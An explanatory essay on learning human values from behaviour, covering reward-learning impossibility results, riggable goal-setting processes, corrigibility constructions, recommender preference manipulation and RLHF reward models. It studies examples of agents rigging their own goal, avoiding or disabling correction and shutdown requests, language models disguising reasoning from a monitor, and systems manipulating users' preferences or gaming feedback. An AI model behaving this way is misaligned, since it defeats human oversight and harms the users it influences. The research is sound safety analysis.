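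Any assumption will narrow the range of possible explanations, but a simple one may favour the wrong explanation. For example, the assumption that people are usually right about how to get what they want excludes the anti-greedy pair and favours the greedy one. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be of the form "humans are fully rational", which would imply that the woman who smokes on eight evenings out of ten wants to.

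An observer who could look inside a person's head might still need such assumptions. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is public. It presses button 0 until someone else presses button X, then it presses button 1, and each further press of X switches it again. It is accurate to say that the agent wants to press button 0 and that X makes it malfunction, but it is also accurate to say that it wants to press whichever button X has selected.

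Mindermann and Armstrong give a case where looking inside the program that produces a person's behaviour does seem to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out the odds from the cards, or perhaps she is in love with him, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he will. For this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants to lose to him.

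This works because the program's variables have helpful names, such as one for Alice's cards and one for Bob's behaviour. A brain has no such labels, so somebody would have to decide which activity counts as an estimate of winning. In practice we would watch Alice in other games, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that this would work, but only because we already make so many assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

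They don't see the result as a reason to give up. They hope that, given a few simple normative assumptions, the rest can be learned from data. But if someone treats the procedure as a definition of human values, those assumptions become part of the definition, and people have to judge whether to accept them.

### Building in particular mistakes

The most direct approach is to decide in advance which mistakes people make and build them into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow takes the $100, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. If both payments come 30 days later, they feel like about $3.23 and $3.44, so he prefers to wait for the larger one, but when the month has passed he changes his mind and takes the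 $100.

The program of Evans and colleagues models a large range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and tendency to choose at random, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have behaved as observed. In one test, a simulated man goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoids another doughnut shop. A program that doesn't model discounting infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability of 0.59 to his preferring the café, since a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

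To check this inference, the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the man preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is weak support because the margin includes an even split. The 0.59 depends on the researchers' assumptions as well as the man's behaviour, and it rises if they assume beforehand that people seldom choose at random. Because human judges are the standard, the program passes if it shares people's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

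With a planner like this, the smoker's eight cigarettes are compatible with a wish to quit. The pleasure comes at once, while the harm comes years later and counts for little at the time. The program treats her values before discounting as what she wants, which favours the preferences she has when planning over the ones she acts on when she lights up. Many smokers would agree with that, but her behaviour would be the same if she cared more about tonight than about being seventy.

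Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student underestimated the work. A program that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft to give the student more writing to do.

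If the program does have the right planner, a person's mistakes can even help it infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above it and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one she prefers. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer people's goals from failed plans by modelling them as planners who think for a while, act and then plan again. In both cases, the researchers specify the form of the planner and infer the goal from behaviour.

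### Learning the mistakes from data

People have too many biases to list, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They represented it as a neural network that takes in a small grid world and a reward function and returns a policy. The demonstrators were simulated. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations.

They knew that this couldn't work without assumptions. They first assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, which is already doubtful for people, who have different habits in different areas of life. This isn't enough, because a person who maximises R in every task is indistinguishable from one who minimises −R in every task. So they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that they know the reward function for some of the tasks. In the second case, they train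 the network on those tasks and then use it to work out the rewards in the rest.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned so inaccurately that it did much worse than an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person. This was an engineering problem, and better networks may well have reduced it since 2019, but they can't remove the need for the extra assumptions. Somebody would still have to provide a set of evenings on which we know what the smoker really wanted.

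Christiano considers a researcher who already has the complete human policy, so the engineering problem of predicting behaviour is solved. He points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate that person. To do better than she does, the AI also needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to leave out. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

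Accuracy, the normal standard in machine learning, can't show whether a model of mistakes is good. A model that treats the cigarettes as mistakes and one that treats the smoke-free evenings as mistakes can both predict eight out of ten. Asking what the brain is built to achieve doesn't solve this either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values.

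Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. Someone driving from one place to another acts roughly rationally and makes roughly random errors, so a simple model works. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. A commenter on his essay proposes that when people's preferences are unclear, an AI should protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies those preferences less well. That might be a good policy, but it adds another normative assumption and requires a way to tell when a preference is unclear.

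### People who are still learning

So far the person has had fixed habits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers somebody who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A recommender system that treated her first month of choices as evidence of settled tastes would misjudge what she likes.

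They first assume only that she is a *no-regret* learner, which means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at predicting her favourite option by guessing at each step that it is whatever she chose last time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her total regret.

The observer can reliably learn only the person's favourite. The proof uses a viewer who watches thrillers from the first day and never stops. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else 0, and also none if she likes every genre equally. These two reward functions are a fixed distance apart, so any guess the observer makes is wrong by at least half that distance for one of them, however long she watches. This matters when there are no thrillers left. Similarly, the canteen woman's perfect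 record of choosing cake doesn't show whether she would take fruit or go hungry when the cake runs out.

An observer can learn more about her rewards if she makes mistakes of the right kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if she chooses in the Boltzmann way and her own estimates of the rewards approach the true ones fast enough, an observer can recover the whole reward function, up to an added constant. As in the smoking example, the observer takes logarithms of how often she picks each option, and the average error tends to zero. Their error bound is worse for options she rarely picks, because the observer learns how much she likes the second-best option from her occasional choices of it.

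This improves on assuming that people are experts from the start, but the guarantee holds only if the learner gets better at pursuing her true reward over time. Someone who has smoked for thirty years has had plenty of time to learn, so under this assumption her settled habit is the best evidence of what she wants, and her early attempts to quit look like exploration.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

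All these methods also assume that a person has one reward function. Suppose the canteen woman has two scales, taste and health, and no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Cake scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, and fruit scores 4 and 7. Neither is better on both scales, so she may regard them as incomparable, but she still has to choose one.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models her as combining the two scales when she has to choose, with a weight w on taste and 1 − w on health, where w varies a little from day to day. In our example, she chooses cake whenever w is above 5/9. If w averages 0.5 and typically varies by about 0.1, she takes cake on roughly 29% of days and fruit on the rest.

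An observer who assumes a single reward function and applies the Boltzmann rule concludes that the person values fruit more than cake by about 0.9 and chooses cake by mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the weight varies only a little, such a person's choices take the same mathematical form as those of someone with a single scale and a limited ability to tell options apart. The apparent noise is largest where her two scales conflict. She would always take a dish that was both tastier and healthier, so a careful observer who saw her choose from enough different menus might notice that her "errors" occur only when taste and health conflict. An observer who assumes the same amount of noise in every choice would miss this.

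If a person is forced to choose between things she can't compare, a robot may wrongly infer that she sometimes makes mistakes, and this can change how it behaves towards her. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide. A robot that is certain of her reward function and models her as sometimes making mistakes never lets her decide. So a perfectly rational person can lose the chance to decide because of choices she was forced to make. Developers who train language models on people's ratings usually force choices in the same way, by asking which of two answers is better.

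Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and learning several reward functions instead of one. In their model, a robot that does this can never do better than by letting a rational person decide, even when it is certain about what she values. But the robot still has no ranking to use when neither option is better on every scale, so it takes no action. In the canteen, somebody would have to choose a weight before the robot could provide lunch.

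## What goes wrong if the agent can influence the procedure that sets its goal?

A household robot that learns what its owner wants while working in her kitchen can influence the behavior it learns from, which it couldn't do if it studied only records of her past choices. Suppose the robot treats her first request of the evening as settling whether its goal is to cook or to tidy, and it can score more points by cooking. Before she comes home, it could hide the dirty plates in a cupboard and spread the groceries across the counter. She would then see food and no mess, and ask for dinner.

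Developers can avoid some of this by having people train a reward function first, then keeping it fixed while the agent maximises it. But reward functions often contain mistakes that people notice only when an agent exploits them, which is a good reason to let people keep correcting the function while the agent works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it.

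A *history*, h, is the full list of what the agent does and observes. A learning process is any rule that takes a complete history and gives a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. R stands for any of the candidates, not for a person's true reward. This definition is broad enough to cover both asking the owner and reading the goal from a note that the agent wrote itself.

If the agent follows policy π, its expected score is

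V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

In this formula, the reward function scores the history, and the history is also the evidence for which reward function to use. An ordinary agent can raise its score only by doing better at a fixed goal, but this agent can also raise it by steering towards histories after which an easier goal counts as the right one. The formula counts both kinds of gain equally.

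### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose you are about to look at a tossed coin, and you give heads a probability of 50%. After looking, you will give it either 100% or 0%, with equal chances, so the average of your possible future beliefs is still 50%. This is called *conservation of expected evidence*. You can expect to learn something, but you can't expect the evidence to move your belief in a particular direction on average, because then you should have changed your belief already.

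*Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the same work, changes the example slightly. The coin lies on a rock, and you may visit it in an hour. What you see then settles your estimate of what it will show an hour later. You can also turn the coin over while you are there, so if you want heads, you can make sure you see heads, even though the setup looks like a normal case of updating a prior on evidence.

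A process that sets an agent's goal is *riggable* if the agent can shift its expected goal by its choice of actions. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h)·R be the mixture of reward functions that the process returns after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected mixture, Σ_h P(h | π)·e(h), is the same for every policy π, and if, after any partial history, the expected mixture given that history doesn't depend on the policy the agent follows from then on.

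Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. Let μ be a complete description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did, and let η be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each such world. An uninfluenceable process is one that satisfies

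P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

for some η. The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect to shift their own beliefs about a fixed fact in a chosen direction.

### Asking a parent

In the running example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so she asks one of her parents, and the answer sets her goal. The banker reward is easier to earn, so she would get 10 if banking became her goal but only 1 if medicine did. Depending on what she believes each parent would say, this way of setting her goal can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but still influenceable, or riggable.

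Suppose she knows that her parents agree, but thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. Then the process is uninfluenceable, because she would learn the same opinion from either parent.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. Whichever parent she asks, she has a 50% chance of each goal, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because no fact about the family could settle which goal is right. Take a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If she asks her mother, she becomes certain of the banker goal whatever her father would have said, so banker must be the right goal in this family. If she asks her father instead, the same reasoning makes doctor the right goal.

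Finally, suppose she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". The process is now riggable, because she chooses her goal by choosing whom to ask. She expects 10 from asking her mother and 1 from asking her father, so she asks her mother.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a comparison with treatment effects, as measured in medical trials. The agent's actions have no average effect on the goal if the process is unriggable, and no effect in any individual case if it is uninfluenceable. A drug that raises blood pressure in half the patients and lowers it equally in the others affects individuals but has no average effect. Similarly, switching from the mother to the father changes the child's goal in every family where the parents disagree, but with independent parents the changes in each direction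 cancel out.

An agent can exploit its influence over the procedure even when the effects cancel out on average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward is reversed. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are. Each reward function has a 50% chance of being chosen whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But although its designers wanted a chess player, the agent will swap the functions and lose every game on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

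Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: an agent with an unriggable process behaves exactly like one with some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because the facts the second agent learns may be very strange. For the child with independent parents, if both parents favour banking, the equivalent process has her learn that her goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If they disagree, she learns that it is an equal mixture of the two. These goals average out to the right ones after each answer, but neither parent has recommended any such goal.

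### Sacrificing every candidate reward

Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the agent loses 1 point if it asks the mother now, whichever career turns out to be the goal.

| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker reward | Score by the doctor reward | Goal she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

The child would score 1 point higher under either reward by asking her father. She still asks her mother, because she compares the 9 she would get as a banker with the 1 she would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Another policy was guaranteed to do better by every candidate goal, so uncertainty about the right goal can't justify her choice.

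They prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the goals but keeps the way histories select them. Different goals must stay different, and a 30–70 mixture of two goals must become a 30–70 mixture of their replacements. Subtracting the mother's penalty from both rewards is one such relabelling.

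The proof builds a table like the one above. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected goals. One can then choose scores for each goal separately, so that the first action is worse by 1 on every goal but leads to the goal on which the agent scores more. Conversely, an unriggable process has the same expected goal whatever the agent does, and that expected goal is a mixture of the candidate goals. Roughly speaking, a policy that does better on every candidate also does better on the mixture, so the agent has no reason to give it up.

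The relabelling condition matters because whether a riggable process wastes anything depends on the candidate rewards. Before the penalty, the child's process was already riggable, but she lost nothing by asking her mother, because each reward gave her the same score whichever parent she asked. Relying on the candidate rewards to prevent waste is uncomfortable, since the process is meant for cases where nobody knows the right reward yet.

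### What would have been in the envelope

An agent can often change what it hears. Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it learn instead from what the agent would have heard if it had behaved in some fixed way, which the agent can't change.

Suppose a new agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This process is uninfluenceable because the contents are already fixed. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. A third version asks for the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

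In the general version, the designers choose a default policy π₀, which may be to do nothing or to do something harmless. In each possible world, the agent works out which histories π₀ would have produced and applies the original learning process to those:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The agent's own policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a version of the career example in a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker reward gives 10 for taking the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for taking the stethoscope, and every turn subtracts 0.1. A "standard" agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks and, if it asks neither, gives each reward half weight. A "counterfactual" agent adopts the answer the mother would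 have given if it had followed a default policy of walking straight to her. The researchers treated her answer as the correct goal and trained both agents by trial and error, repeating each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the agent knows in advance | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
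| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, with equal chances of either answer | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent spends four turns asking the mother a question whose answer it can already predict. It asks because its rule gives the banker reward full weight only if the history contains her answer. Going straight to the money would have scored higher on both rewards, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

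When both parents would say "doctor", the agent refuses to ask. Until it asks, the banker reward keeps half its weight, so the agent values the money at 5, minus 0.1 for the turn. If it asked, it could get a reward of at most 1. The money is worth nothing under the goal that either parent would have given it.

When the parents' answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects to average 5.2, the mean of 9.7 and 0.7. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him. Judged by her answer, the agent has then spent three turns collecting the wrong thing, which lowers its real average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0.

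These results illustrate the theory, but they are little evidence of how often real systems would behave this way, because the researchers designed the grid so that the agent could gain by influencing the procedure that sets its goal. The "real" scores also depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right. If they had chosen the father instead, the standard agent's 5.2 would have been accurate.

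### The price of deciding in advance

The default policy is easy to specify on a grid, where it is three steps east. It is harder to say what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched on a kitchen robot. Its owner might have hired a cleaner, or never thought about the question. Armstrong and colleagues add that even "ask a parent" needs definitions of asking and of a parent, which they don't attempt. Designers have to settle a great deal rigorously before the agent starts rather than rely on fixing it later, because a process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable.

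A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine change of mind. Suppose the owner tries the robot's cooking, hates it and tells the robot to stick to tidying. If nobody had switched the robot on, she would never have tasted its food and might well have written "cook". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a counterfactual agent can disregard a real update to its reward function if people would not have made that update under the default policy.

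Designers could instead have the agent treat everything people tell it as evidence about a fixed intended reward. Such an agent can't change the intended reward, but it may have a strong incentive to learn more about it, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate its user by force. It also needs a normative assumption about how people's statements relate to what they want. If its designers choose a poor one, the agent may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

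*Reward function learning*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, accepts that methods using human feedback are generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. It suggests that a little rigging might be acceptable if a method has other advantages, and proposes research into measuring and limiting it.

### Letting people change the goal

An agent usually does worse at its current goal if it lets people replace that goal. This makes it harder to rely on people to correct a wrong goal, which might otherwise mean the agent needn't learn its goal perfectly.

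Everitt and colleagues show this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The floor has two switches, which set whether rocks and diamonds add or subtract reward. An ordinary agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives, sets both switches to add reward and collects both rocks and diamonds.

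To find out which agents have a reason to interfere, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward, and even then it may not have one. In the ordinary agent's diagram, such a chain runs through the reward function that will later score the agent.

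One way to break this chain is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by making a future function give higher rewards, so it leaves the switches alone. But if it foresees that the user's correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its current goal would guide all its future actions, even though people may change that goal. This agent neither touches the switches nor avoids the user. But because it doesn't prepare for a change of goal, it may put itself where it can't achieve the new one.

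These results assume, for example, that other people can't read the agent's reward function. If they could, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a more general way to construct *corrigible* goals, which give an agent no reason to resist changes sent through agreed channels. In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target, but the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. If the designers penalise the agent for refusing a request, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting one, it stays on the tile to trigger requests.

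Hudson first gives the agent the power to refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on the button. Each action then earns the value that the original goal would have predicted for it *if the agent refused all updates*, plus a small bonus δ for choosing to accept them:

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and ignores later rewards, so it has no incentive to keep its goal. The direct route scores highest because it does best under the original goal, and accepting scores δ more than refusing. The agent gains nothing by loitering, since the bonus depends on choosing to accept, not on whether a request arrives.

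Hudson proves that the construction yields a corrigible goal with no loss of performance, provided the original goal doesn't value its own survival and agents with different goals have the same effects when they take the same action. The construction produced the intended behaviour in grid experiments. Instructions based on the same idea also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from shutting them down. But the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so doesn't set back its goal, so designers must make sure that every way of blocking them does.

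This avoids the conflict that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because the agent's reward for an action doesn't depend on which update people send. But Hudson asks whether an agent allows updates. Somebody still has to choose the new goal, and an agent that talks to its users all day may have influenced that choice for other reasons.

### Learning the wrong thing

A learning process that the agent cannot influence can still be a terrible definition of human values. *Learning and manipulating learning* adapts the puzzle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a randomly chosen guard at once and treat his answer as correct, or it could wait until it is sure which guard is honest and then ask him.

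The second plan sounds much better, but it is riggable. Suppose the AI is almost sure which guard is honest and expects him to say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI can avoid becoming certain which guard is honest, so that it never has to ask him, or it can take control of him and make him say "death".

Asking a random guard, however, is a proper learning process. If he says "cake", then either he is honest and people prefer cake, or he is lying and they prefer death. The AI has ruled out half the possibilities and learned a real fact about the world. But when people want cake, it will still kill them about half the time. *Reward function learning* gives shorter examples of the same kind. A robot is uninfluenceable if it does the opposite of what an adult asks, obeys an infant who answers at random, or never learns anything.

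A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a different objection. Suppose a learning process always selects a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can't change which function is selected. But the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The reader thought this line of mathematics was probably a dead end without further constraints, such as modelling the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the agent's surroundings.

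The theorems concern only whether the agent can shift its goal, so it is fair to defend them by saying that the fault lies in the goal of counting smiles and not in the learning process. That defence is less helpful to someone who wants to use the procedure as a definition of human values. An obvious complaint about an agent that maximises smiles is that it manipulates people, and a reader could easily expect the word "uninfluenceable" to rule that out.

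### Goals that change the people who hold them

In the smile example, the goal stays fixed while the agent changes the person. Changing people is hard to avoid whenever they are a source of evidence. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that when an AI asks someone about their preferences, both the AI and the person learn about those preferences, and the person also forms new ones. He thinks these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that forming new preferences is essential because existing ones are so incomplete. An AI could also manipulate people by influencing the preferences they form.

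*Constructive Alignment* gathers psychological evidence that supports the same conclusion. After people choose between two options, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, which fits Armstrong's suspicion that values change most easily on matters people have thought about least. A robot that learns its owner's tastes by asking her to choose between pairs of dinners may therefore create some of the tastes it records.

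A reader suggested that the AI could ask the questions with the highest *value of information*, meaning the questions whose answers would most improve its later decisions. Armstrong objected that the most valuable series of questions might be one that leads the person to ask for a lobotomy and a lifetime of drugged pleasure, because an AI could satisfy that wish so completely. The reader replied that an AI that follows conservation of expected evidence can't expect any series of questions to raise its estimate of how much people want this. Armstrong answered that this was exactly his definition of unriggable. They agreed on the requirement, but neither showed how to meet it when the person's preferences change as she answers.

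*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such a person. In the model, θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and R_θ is the scores a person in that state would give to outcomes. The AI's actions can change θ.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first recommendation scores −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. Suppose the system maximises the sum of these scores, each based on Bob's standards at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step adds 100, so the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him and keep him converted.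 Systems that maximise clicks over time are similar, because a click records what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states of mind who can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the second state allows a higher long-run average score than the first, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the lasting gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making it.

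Making the agent plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next click will recommend clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them distrust its recommendations later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid this, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) proposes a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence on users. The test compares its recommendations with those the same learning process would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. If they differ, the system is exploiting its influence. The test would identify this behaviour but wouldn't show whether it is bad, because a language course that introduces beginners to poetry they will later love could also fail.

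So which of Bob's states of mind should count? Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Lets the AI change the person first and collect approval afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holds people to early views and can still push them into a life they come to hate |
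| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improvements the AI could bring, and can still cause bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Allows clickbait and weakens the system |
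| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

"Initial reward" can give the AI a reason to change people, even though it ignores all their later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but left alone he won't pursue it. By his initial standards, an AI should encourage him to become a poet and to remain one. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10.

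"Natural shifts" is closely related to the envelope, since it scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI. The AI therefore can't improve its score by changing those preferences. But this definition also gives the wrong result for Derek. Without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the AI makes him one. A counterfactual definition can stop the agent from tampering with the standard, but the agent can still change the person to meet it.

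Bob's original preferences are not necessarily the legitimate ones just because the AI produced the others. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence may seem desirable if we keep the same numbers but change the story. Suppose the −100 is a boy's first piano lesson, which he hates, and each +100 is a later lesson, after he has come to love playing. Most people would side with the boy's later self. The formal structure is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from a normative assumption about which changes are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* also accepts that education and public health deliberately shape what people want, and proposes governing AI's influence on preferences, with limits on manipulation, instead of trying to eliminate it.

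These toy examples are meant to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every state of mind a person could reach and what would lead to each one. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because Bob's two selves still disagree even when the AI knows both perfectly. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

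The same question arises for language models that influence the people who rate them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) distinguishes "feedback gaming", in which a model wins good ratings by exploiting a user's existing weaknesses, from more lasting tampering that changes what the user values.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious of the eight objectives. It allows an AI to influence someone only if none of that person's possible selves would be worse off than if the AI had done nothing. The AI could therefore teach a pupil who would welcome the lesson both before and after it. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

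## What goes wrong if values are whatever people rate highly?

Developers of language models can show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. This can get a more considered judgement than a click. It also has an advantage over watching what people do, because someone who couldn't write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such judgements into a training target.

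### From comparisons to a reward

Developers first fit the model that predicts these judgements, known as the *reward model*. It gives each answer a number r. The usual assumption is that a person who sees answers a and b prefers a with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

which is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If 80% of people prefer a, its reward is higher than b's by ln 4, or about 1.39. The smoker's cigarettes came out ahead by the same amount, because this formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and only two options.

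To fit the rewards, a program computes the probability that the formula gives to each choice people made in the recorded comparisons. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.22 for a choice given a probability of 80% and 1.61 for one given 20%. Training adjusts the rewards until the average penalty is as low as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so this training can go on for much longer than any rater could work.

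If the procedure is read as a definition, "good" means "what raters would prefer". Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies here too, since rating is a kind of behaviour. The logistic formula supplies the normative assumption that raters make random mistakes, and make fewer when one answer is much better. But some mistakes aren't random. People rate things partly by what they expect them to lead to, and an AI can get a high rating without benefiting the rater.

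### Rating the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She could make the same choice because she likes vegetables more, or because she wants to be healthy even though she dislikes them. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

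They construct an abstract example with three states to show how much harm this confusion can do. We can think of the states as home, an airport and a beach, with a woman spending each day in one of them. A day at home is worth 0 to her, a day at the airport −1 and a day at the beach 20. Whenever she tries to leave home, she has a 1 in 15 chance of getting a flight, which puts her at the airport the next day. From there she can go on to the beach or stay. After one day at the beach, she returns home.

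Her best plan is to travel whenever she can. On average she then spends fifteen days at home, one at the airport and one at the beach, which gives her 19 points in 17 days, or about 1.12 a day. Her worst plan is to go to the airport and stay there forever, which gives her −1 point a day.

Suppose someone asks her whether she would rather be at home or at the airport. She says the airport, because the beach comes next. Her answer reflects the *value* of being there, which includes later rewards as well as today's. From the airport, she collects 19 points over two days and then is back home. She would collect 2.24 points over two average days, so being at the airport is worth about 16.8 points more to her than being at home. By the same reasoning, being at the beach is worth about 18.9 points more than being at home.
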